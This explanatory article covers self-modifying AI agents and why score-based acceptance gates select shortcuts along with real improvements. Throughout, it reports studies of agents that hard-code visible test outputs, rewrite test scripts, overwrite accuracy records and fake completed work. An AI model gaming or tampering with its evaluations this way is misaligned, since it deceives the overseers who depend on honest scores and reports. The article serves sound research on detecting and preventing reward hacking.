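# Self-modifying AI agents: why rewriting their own strategy speeds up shortcuts as well as real improvement

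## What a self-modifying agent can change, and what counts as a shortcut

A self-modifying AI agent is an AI system that can change the plans, prompts, memory or program code that govern its later behaviour. Nearly all current ones are built around a large language model, which can only produce text in response to text. To repair a bug or run an experiment, the model needs software that assembles its prompts, carries out its commands, stores notes and controls when the work stops. Engineers call this software the harness, though the term "scaffold" also appears in some papers.

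*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The paper defines self-improvement as an agent using the results of its own runs to make a lasting change to θ or Σ. Working notes that disappear at the end of a task do not count, even if they help with that task.

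Developers build self-modifying agents because tuning a harness by hand is slow, and a harness that works well with one model often works poorly with the next. An agent that tunes its own harness needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and in practice it uses its score on a set of tasks. But some changes raise the score without making the agent better at the work.

### One round of the loop

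A coding agent is a convenient example. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for cheating in programming, gives the agent a folder with four files: a problem statement, a solution file to fill in, a file of test cases with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the solution on those cases and reports which ones pass. The agent can read, edit and run all four. The benchmark also sets aside a random 30% of the original cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent about them. These are held-out tests, which means the agent cannot see their contents while it works.

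The agents in *EvilGenie* solve problems and do not rewrite themselves. Suppose that one could, and that the share of visible tests it passes decides which version of it survives. In one round, the agent might read the logs of earlier runs, find that it often submits code it has never executed, and propose changing its harness to run every solution on a few sample inputs before submitting. The edited version attempts a batch of problems, and an evaluator, which may be a test suite, a script or another model, scores its behaviour. An acceptance gate then compares that score with the old one and keeps or rejects the edit. The system records the version and its score, and the next round starts from whichever version the gate kept. Over many rounds, the kept versions form a lineage, the current agent's chain of ancestors.

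Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, ran one of the simplest loops of this kind. Their system throws no version away. It stores each one in an archive with its results, picks the best performer so far, and has that version write the next edit. "Best" means the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / 10 dollars)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 seconds)),

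where the score runs from 0 to 1, and running out of time halves the total. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about 7,000 dollars, the agent went from solving 17% to solving 53% of a fixed set of 50 real software bugs. The path was bumpy: version 13 solved 27%, version 14 reached the 53%, and version 15 fell back slightly to 51%.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) puts a stricter gate in the same place. The edited code must run, and the new version must do no worse on a separate set of validation tasks. The experiment also capped the amount of text the agent could process per task. One proposed edit raised the number of turns the agent could take from 12 to 18. Its results on the development tasks jumped, but its results on the validation tasks dropped and it exceeded the cap. The gate rejected the edit, whereas a gate that checked only the development tasks would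 have accepted it.

An error can enter at any stage of the round, including those that look like bookkeeping. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, divide the loop into execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation (passing versions, records and memory to later rounds). Their opening example is a harness change in which most of the edits are harmless, but two lines replace the overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it to disk. The agent ran honestly and the evaluator computed the right number, but later rounds read the false record.

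### What the agent may edit

The narrowest thing an agent can rewrite is a plan or strategy note, a text file that it rereads when it starts a task. Shah and Kathrotia tested this by letting an agent add lessons to a rules file but change nothing else. The file's first rule forbade finishing with an empty or untested change. On 20 held-out tasks, the share of runs that ended without a check still rose from 15% to 30%, a difference of three runs. That is too few to show that the rule did harm, but it does show that the agent could read the rule and still break it.

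The next thing an agent can change is its prompts, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Editing one affects every task at once. Memory is broader still, since it includes both what the agent stores from past runs and the rules for looking it up later. The model may still follow or ignore any of this material.

Harness code works differently because the computer runs it whether or not the model follows instructions. When Shah and Kathrotia allowed code edits, the resulting harness blocked the agent from finishing if it had changed nothing, if the edited files did not compile, or if its test run failed. No run on the same 20 tasks ended unchecked. Code edits can also give an agent new abilities. Robeyns and colleagues' agent could at first change a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote itself tools for editing just the relevant lines.

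An agent has even wider scope to change itself if it can edit the procedure that proposes its edits. In many systems, people write that procedure and the agent cannot change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made it editable along with the rest of the harness, but kept the evaluator, the task data and the underlying model fixed.

The widest level is the model's weights. Most self-modifying agents of 2025 and 2026 do not change them. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lists six systems that fully edit their own harness, five of which never change the weights. Training is expensive and hard to undo, whereas a harness edit is a change to a file. Many of these agents also run on commercial models whose weights are not released. The exception is SIA itself, in which a supervising model chooses at each step between rewriting the harness and retraining the agent's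 model. On a task of sorting Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges, harness edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50%, and weight updates then raised it to 70.1%. According to the paper, however, the training step ran its candidate programs on the test portion of the data, so the 70.1% figure is a poor guide to how the system would perform on new cases.

This ladder does not include the evaluator. Designers generally mean to keep it out of the agent's reach, but whether it stays there depends on file permissions rather than the design document. An agent authorized to edit only its own harness can also edit its evaluator if it has a shell and the test script is in a folder it can write to.

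### Gains, shortcuts and tampering

The true objective is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone can measure it. For the coding agent, it is a program that solves the stated problem on every valid input. The proxy score is the number the loop uses in its place, here the share of visible tests passed. The two can differ even when the agent does nothing odd. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews tasks built from real software projects and reports tests that required a typo in the expected output, and instructions that pointed to private chat discussions the agent could not open.

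Now consider three edits that the self-modifying coding agent might make to its harness:

- It adds a step that invents extra inputs for each problem and compares the solution's answers with those of a slow but reliable program. The agent catches more of its own mistakes and passes more tests, visible or not. This is a real gain.
- It adds a helper that opens the file of test cases and copies the expected outputs into the solution as a lookup table. The visible score goes to 100%, and the program fails on nearly any other input. The test file and the script are untouched and work exactly as intended. This is reward hacking by gaming a fixed test.
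- It rewrites the test script so that every case comes out as a pass. The score again goes to 100%, and it no longer measures the program at all. This is tampering.

The lookup table and the rewritten script are both shortcuts, meaning changes that raise the proxy score without a matching gain in the true objective. Reward hacking means using shortcuts to exploit a proxy score. Tampering is reward hacking that alters the scoring, its inputs or its records, as in the case of the false accuracy of 1.0. Tampering and other reward hacking need different defences. Write-protecting the test files stops the agent from rewriting the script but not from building the lookup table, which only requires reading them. Held-out cases expose the lookup table, but they don't help if the agent can rewrite the script that runs them.

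Researchers differ on whether intent belongs in the definition. The instructions for an automated judge in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) ask about the purpose of a piece of code: a hack is code meant to pass the tests by some route other than a correct general implementation. Wang and colleagues leave purpose out and classify an edit by comparing the system before and after it. For a loop that selects by score, leaving it out is the better choice. The gate receives a number and no account of motives. An agent that special-cases a test in good faith, having mistaken an example for the specification, gets the same reward as one that set out to cheat. (Wang and colleagues use "harness tampering" more broadly than tampering in the sense above. It also takes in edits that break rules on access or on the origin of data, even where no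 score goes up.)

Some cases are hard to classify. The coding tool Claude Code, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, was given 145 problems with sound tests and submitted what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution to about a fifth of them. Such a program might compute the answer properly for small inputs and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. That is partly a gain and partly a shortcut, and three of these programs also passed the held-out tests. In another run, Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script even though its solution was correct under the original one. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, which is reasonable because an agent that habitually edits the script will sometimes do so when its solution is wrong.

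Plain lookup tables were rare on the problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex produced one, Claude Code three and Gemini none. On nine other problems, whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, they produced four, three and two respectively. The sample is small, but the overall increase is to be expected, because a bad test can make special-casing the only way to pass.

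An agent's most frequent shortcut is not necessarily its most successful one. The Qwen Team reviewed runs of its own Qwen-Turbo model on training tasks in an environment it had already hardened against cheating. The model overfitted to visible tests in 30% of runs, interfered with the expected answers in under 4%, and interfered with the evaluation machinery in about 8%. All three kinds of run passed less often than the model's average of 60%, perhaps partly because hard tasks provoke such behaviour. The model fetched a ready-made solution in only 4% of runs, but 72% of those passed. In that environment, a loop that keeps whatever scores well would therefore have favoured fetching solutions over the other three shortcuts.

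### From proof to measurement

Self-rewriting programs and the shortcuts they find long predate language models. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could edit its own rules of thumb. It gave each concept a Worth score of up to 1000 and, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* recounts, recorded who or what had created it. One early rule climbed almost to the top by adding its own name to the discoverers of every valuable new conjecture, and Lenat eventually moved a small core of code out of the program's reach. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a far stricter requirement for self-modification. His theoretical machine contains a problem solver and a proof searcher, and it rewrites itself only after proving that switching now yields higher expected utility than keeping its code and continuing to search. Utility is typically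 the sum of all rewards from the present to the end of the machine's life. Nobody can produce such proofs for a working language-model agent. Even an obvious-looking improvement, such as an extra testing tool, may help in one setting and confuse the model in another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with results on coding benchmarks, and most later systems also rely on measured results.

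Schmidhuber's guarantee holds relative to a utility function and a set of axioms that somebody has to write down, so a machine with the wrong utility function would provably improve at the wrong thing. But the proof requirement would not let an edit through merely because it happened to suit 50 particular problems, whereas a gate based on benchmark scores can. A benchmark covers a finite list of tasks, and the scripts and files that deliver its score to the gate may themselves be open to change. An edit can therefore raise the score either by making the agent better or by exploiting the difference between the score and the objective, and the gate cannot tell which from the score alone.

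The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the stated assumption that a higher benchmark score means better coding, and that better coding means better self-modification. If the higher score came from a shortcut, the agent is no better at its tasks or at improving itself, yet its successors will start from its code. Faster search finds more shortcuts as well as more real improvements. When does it produce better agents rather than just higher scores?

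## How choosing by score selects shortcuts along with real improvements

An acceptance gate that compares scores keeps only the few proposed edits that scored well. Optimisation pressure is the strength of that selection. It rises when the loop tries more candidates before keeping one, when it runs for more rounds, and when the agent studies earlier scores before proposing the next edit. More pressure produces better agents as long as high scores come mainly from good work. How long that lasts depends on the errors in the score.

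### The best of many candidates

Write each candidate's score as

score = true value + error,

where the true value is how far the edit advances the true objective. The error is everything else that moves the number, such as an easy batch of tasks, random variation between runs, a faulty test or a shortcut. Suppose that the errors average zero, so that the score of any one candidate is a fair estimate. The top score out of many is still not a fair estimate. Between two edits of equal merit, the one with the more flattering error wins, and a mediocre edit with a large error in its favour can beat a good edit that had bad luck.

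Suppose each of 100 candidates gets a score equal to its true value plus an error. The true values and errors are all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winner's expected score is 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. True value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.77. Choosing by true value instead would yield a candidate worth about 2.51 on average.

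If errors and true values have different spreads, the real share of the winner's score is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. When errors are spread twice as widely as true values, that share is one fifth, so the winner of 100 candidates scores about 5.6 but has a true value of about 1.1. Trying more candidates still yields a better agent, though the score overstates the improvement by a growing amount. In the equal-spread case, the winner's true value rises from 1.09 with 10 candidates to 2.29 with 1,000.

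*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. If the options are all equally good, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten. The excess is smaller when the options differ in true value or when their errors tend to go in the same direction. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a general proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so the estimate exceeds the true value by at least as much for A as for B. For B the excess averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the identity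 of B does not depend on them, so for A it averages zero or more.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection tasks. Another 600 held-out tasks, not used for selection, gave a much better estimate of true accuracy. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the version they would have replaced. The loop's final score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

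A high share of harmful proposals makes the problem worse, even if the gate tests only one candidate at a time. An edit that makes the agent worse by one standard error of the measurement will still pass the gate by luck about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that when such an edit passes, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a similar problem in searches for agent harnesses, comparing two evolutionary search methods with random sampling. The winning harnesses lost much of their accuracy on the test set, and all of them did worse than a simple majority vote. The paper concludes that they were selected more because of variation in the evaluations than because they performed well. Scores do not always drop on re-evaluation. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a search for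 reward signals to use in training, all three finalists of an evolutionary method scored lower when evaluated again with new random seeds, while all three finalists of a random search scored higher. Luck in the original scores explains the falls but not the rises, and the paper notes that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty.

Running the evaluation again removes errors caused by chance, at least on average, but not those caused by a shortcut. A lookup table of expected outputs scores just as well on the second run because the error in its score comes from the test itself.

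### Heavy tails and rare shortcuts

In the normal example, half of the winner's score is real no matter how many candidates the loop tries. This result depends on the shape of the error distribution. A normal distribution has light tails, so very large values are extremely rare, and when the sum of two normal quantities is unusually high, both are probably fairly high. With a heavy-tailed distribution, an unusually high sum is more likely to come from a single enormous value.

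*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens when selection keeps only candidates whose scores exceed a threshold and the threshold rises without limit. If the errors in the scores are independent of the true values and have light enough tails, the expected true value of the surviving candidates also rises without limit, as long as the true values have no upper bound. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values have sufficiently lighter ones, the survivors' expected true value falls back to the average of all candidates, despite their enormous scores. A huge error is enough to lift a candidate over the threshold, so clearing it is almost no evidence of a high true value.

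The paper is mainly about training language models on a learned reward, a model's estimate of what people would approve of. Kwa and colleagues sampled the outputs of two such reward models and found them consistent with light tails. That would be reassuring if errors were independent of true values, but they think errors often are not. In their example, every error is light-tailed and averages zero at each level of true value, but only candidates of middling value have any error. Hard selection then picks middling candidates, because only their scores can be inflated. Coding shortcuts break independence more directly, because an agent usually submits a lookup table in place of a working program, so the large error comes with a true value near zero.

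A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense. But a gate that uses only the score will still keep a shortcut that scores higher than the best honest edit. If one proposal in 100 is such a shortcut and proposals are independent, the chance of at least one appearing in n proposals is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 proposals, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

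The table below adds these shortcuts to the earlier example. True values and ordinary errors are still standard normal, but one candidate in 100 also has a shortcut that adds 10 points to its score without raising its true value.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one shortcut | Winner's score without shortcuts | Its true value | Winner's score with shortcuts | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
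| 10 | 10% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 22% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 87% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 99% | 4.3 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 0.8 |

With shortcuts available, the winner's true value peaks at around 25 candidates. Between 25 and 200 candidates, it falls by almost half while the score more than doubles. It recovers a little at 500 because the pool then contains several candidates with shortcuts, and the highest-scoring of these tends to include a decent edit as well. If the shortcut replaced the real work, as a lookup table does, the true value would not recover.

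Real loops differ from this model in ways that could make shortcuts less or more common. A person may notice a suspiciously large jump in the score. But an agent that has seen one shortcut succeed may propose more like it, and later versions inherit any change that passes the gate.

### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its best-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is a useful slogan, but it gives no way to tell which measures will fail.

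Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced it with a definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to collect, with later rewards discounted. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

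A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ would raise the score but lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no increase in the score can lower the true reward. For a self-modifying agent, π can stand for the current version and π′ for a proposed replacement.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because a higher proxy score always means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, and missing the kitchen can at most cancel out that gain. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Small differences in the true values can matter too. A proxy that counts all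 three rooms equally is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

It turns out that unhackable proxies are very hard to come by. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. Either it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. Restricting the set to policies that already do well on the proxy does not help. For a finite set of policies, by contrast, an unhackable proxy that avoids both cases always exists, provided the policies differ enough in their behaviour. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the exact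 condition, which the original paper stated too weakly.)

The more hopeful theorem gives designers little help in choosing a score, even though a loop compares only a finite number of agent versions. It shows only that a suitable proxy exists for a given set of policies. Designers have to fix the score before they know what versions the agent will propose, and finding that proxy would require knowing the true reward of each one. The theorems also concern simplified environments with a finite number of states and actions.

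A proxy can be hackable but unlikely to be hacked, because the definition of hackability covers any bad exchange in the set, however small the loss and however unlikely a search is to find it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict for this reason. The danger also depends on how often the search finds such an exchange and how many points it is worth, which the arithmetic of selection partly accounts for. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of an ordinary base policy. For a self-modifying agent, the version that started the loop would be a natural base. Under this definition, an agent that finds a lookup table but is otherwise as good as before would not count as hacking, even though its score has risen without any real improvement.

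### SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a coding agent's test score can run ahead of the quality of its program. Their benchmark has 30 tasks in which an agent must write a complete system, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Held-out tests then combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. Each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets, which shows that the tests are possible to satisfy. The measure of reward hacking is

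gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Nearly every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely, and the gap between the two grew with the size of the program. The abstract puts the growth at 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and specifies that this is for the 90th percentile of the gap, so the figure describes bad runs rather than typical ones. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

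Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Their visible scores were barely higher than those of weaker models, but their programs did better on tests that combined features.

The study also varied the search method used with each agent. AIDE builds a tree of programs and keeps expanding the highest-scoring one. Linear repeatedly improves a single program and returns the last version, while Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version so far. No method was reliably safer than the others. OpenAI's Codex had its best held-out results with AIDE, but OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with AIDE. Longer search did not close the gap either. For Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the typical gap rose in the later steps, and the worst cases often became more severe. The gap changed less over the course of the search with Autoresearch, so longer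 search does not always widen it.

In one run on the C compiler task, Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also produced a "compiler" built around a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which it had made by running the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it and discarded the real compiler, as any rule based on the visible score would have done.

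### Gaming or inability?

Few of the failures in SpecBench were so blatant. Zhao and colleagues call the most common type feature isolation. In the database task, for example, an agent might write separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, with no way to pass information between them. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A programmer with limited skill could have written it without trying to cheat. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, which also fits this explanation, since a better programmer should do better on the harder tests.

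Zhao and colleagues reply that the held-out tests check only what the specification requires. That makes the tests fair, but it does not explain why a program fails them. In one experiment, they added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently make the features work together, but had not done so when the visible tests didn't check for it. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved, which suggests that the agent had real difficulty with those tasks. Both causes contribute to the gap, so it is best read as a measure of how much the visible score overstates the quality of the program.

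A test score can overstate how well a program works even without any attempt to cheat. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed every test in the large suite of valid C programs that its developers had used. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the failures came from programs with errors, such as a variable defined twice, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The developers' suite had never checked for this.

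An experiment can separate gaming from inability by making it impossible to pass the tests while following the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this by changing the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions say a function should return 4, the altered test passes only if it returns 5. Inability can't explain a pass, but an agent might still have followed the test in good faith because it thought the instructions were wrong.

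Other evidence complicates the finding that stronger models have smaller gaps. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from software bugs that people have already fixed. In 63% of the problems that Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had looked up the existing fix. Its score dropped sharply when the auditors hid the project's history and restricted internet access. Jain concludes that smarter models are becoming more resourceful at gaming such benchmarks. The two results are compatible because SpecBench tasks reward the ability to build a coherent system, which stronger models do better, whereas a benchmark with findable answers also rewards the ability to find them.

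### Gains on the proxy alone

Before SpecBench, the same researchers studied what happens when an agent keeps optimising one piece of code. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), they ran three models for 100 steps on two sets of tasks. "Self-improving" is a loose description, because the agents edited the code they were optimising, not their own harness. But the loop of proposing, scoring and selecting changes is the same as in agents that do rewrite their harness.

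The first set was 43 kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) from KernelBench. The agent saw how much faster its kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers measured whether the kernel sped up a full training run for an AI model. The second set was 10 optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on a limited number of cases, and the researchers scored it on the full set. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if it improved the measure the agent saw without improving the one they used. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench.

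These percentages cover more than deliberate exploits. Doubling a kernel's speed is a real speedup, but it may barely change the total time of a training run if the kernel takes up a tiny share of it. On ALE-Bench, some of the failures could result from the optimizer's curse on a small number of cases. The figures still show how often a gate relying on the visible score would have been wrong.

The growth of the gap over time is harder to dismiss. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The paper suggests that the early steps find most of the legitimate improvements and that later steps increasingly find changes that improve only the proxy. Similarly, in the table above, the score keeps rising after the true value has peaked. This pattern is not inevitable. *Recursive self-improvement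 of AI research agents* (2026), from the same group, found less reward hacking in later versions of an agent that rewrote its own harness.

The researchers also tried a remedy they call retrospection. At certain points the model reviewed the history of its edits and scores, judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark, and passed any warning on to the next round of proposals. On KernelBench, the rate of reward hacking was 78.5% without these reviews. It fell to 61.5% when each step had a 15% probability of triggering a review, and to 59.1% when every new best score triggered one. But with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the rates were 81.6% and 79.9%, no better than without reviews. There is no obvious reason why 15% should work when slightly lower and higher probabilities do not, so part of the improvement may be random variation.

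On ALE-Bench, reward hacking rose from 44.1% to 64.8% when the model reviewed every new best score, though this increase is also uncertain because there were only 10 problems. The reviews were a weak remedy because they did not change the score or the selection rule, so a shortcut that survived the model's criticism kept its advantage.

### What reflection adds to the search

The calculation with one shortcut in 100 proposals assumes that each proposal is independent of the earlier ones. A language model that sees its earlier attempts and their scores can find both real improvements and shortcuts more often than that assumption implies. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, in an experiment that changed neither the model's weights nor its harness code. The model attempted a task, received its reward and, if the reward was too low,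 had to reflect on how to improve before trying again. All the attempts and reflections stayed in its context, the text that the model reads before it answers.

In the main task, the model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with repeated reflection. Three stronger models, which had rarely or never done it on a single attempt, reached rates of up to 97% with reflection. A test that gives a model only one try can therefore miss behaviour that appears after a few rounds of feedback.

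The experiment was limited because it offered no honest way to earn a high reward, so the models never had to choose between a shortcut and real work. Reflection alone also never led them to rewrite the code that computed their reward, the most serious act available to them. That happened only after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on successful examples of gaming, and even then very rarely.

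The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still show the behaviour. In *COBALT* (2026), models revised their code in response to test results that were sometimes wrong, and they could not edit the tests. Even the latest models in the study often changed their programs to fit the false feedback. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used small grid puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Models with no training on the puzzles earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden objective. Some of the behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so a low rate of gaming can be a sign of inability.

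In the broadest of these studies, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a model has to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and the evaluation checks only that every answer has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the evaluation script and made up a summary of an article it had never seen. Every model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

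They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. The trained versions gamed between 32% and 170% more often. On average, the rate quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. The researchers suggest that the increase was larger in coding because much of the training used coding problems. Such training also selects by score, but it changes the model's weights, so a self-modifying agent may already tend to look for shortcuts before its first round. Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. All of them gamed more at high effort than at low, but for half of them the difference was within the margin of error. Telling a model not to exploit the setting, or giving it a way to decline the task, reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it.

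A model's ability to find loopholes can also help to close them. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same kind of repeated reflection, but has the model revise the faulty specification as well as its answer.

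## How rewriting the strategy speeds up gains and passes on shortcuts

In an ordinary search, the program that proposes candidates stays the same throughout. In a self-modifying agent, an accepted edit can change how the agent looks for the next one, and every version built on the accepted edit inherits it. This applies to shortcuts as well as to real improvements.

### A model of the speed-up

If 1 proposal in 100 is a shortcut that passes the gate, as before, an agent that makes 10 proposals a round has a 9.6% chance of producing at least one such shortcut each round, and the first one takes about 10.5 rounds on average. If the agent has accepted an edit that lets it run experiments in parallel and make 20 proposals a round, the chance rises to 18.2% and the average wait falls to about 5.5 rounds. If the agent starts at 10 proposals a round and doubles to 20 only after the fifth round,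 the average wait from the start is about 7.5 rounds.

Real improvements also arrive sooner. If 1 proposal in 20 is a real improvement, the average wait for the first falls from 2.5 rounds to 1.6. At either speed, the agent finds an average of five real improvements for every shortcut, but the doubling leaves less time to notice a problem. If a person reviews the agent every ten rounds, the chance that a shortcut appears before the first review rises from 63% to 87%.

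Some edits also change the mix of proposals. A better debugger might double the share of real improvements without changing the share of shortcuts. A tool that proposes more of whatever scored well in the past could raise both, and it would favour shortcuts if they had scored higher. Arithmetic alone does not determine which kind of edit an agent will find first.

Inheritance makes a bigger difference over a long run. If every round started again from the original agent, a shortcut found in round 3 would not affect round 4. In a lineage that keeps every accepted edit, the chance that the current version contains a shortcut rises from 63% after 10 rounds to over 99.9% after 80. The chance may be lower in real lineages, since a later rewrite can delete a shortcut by accident, or it may be higher if agents imitate the shortcuts they inherit.

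### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each iteration the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring high scorers but giving every version some chance. A model, given a fixed prompt, studies the parent's benchmark logs and proposes one general improvement, which the parent then writes into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

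Zhang and colleagues ran this loop for 80 iterations on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The share of bugs solved rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so the gain came from the harness. Useful edits included tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single string, and a workflow that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best.

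The researchers also ran two versions of the system, each with one component removed, and the full system beat both. In the first version, the original agent wrote every edit, even after the system had produced improved agents. Scores rose in the early iterations and then levelled off. The second version had no archive, and each agent built on the latest one, so a single bad edit could hold back every agent after it.

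The first comparison is the evidence for acceleration, because it isolates the effect of letting improved agents write the edits. The second helps explain why designers keep archives despite the risk of keeping bad code. At iterations 4 and 56, the ancestors of the final best agent scored lower than their parents, so a gate that required improvement at every step would have rejected them.

The 50% figure comes from tasks the system also used for selection, so it probably includes some luck. A second benchmark, Polyglot, suggests how much. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the system had not used. About 70% of the measured gain therefore carried over to the full benchmark.

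Zhang and colleagues also gave the final harnesses to other models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the new harness raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5%. This is strong evidence that the edits helped models other than the one that wrote them. On Polyglot, the gains were only 1.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these as successful transfer too, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

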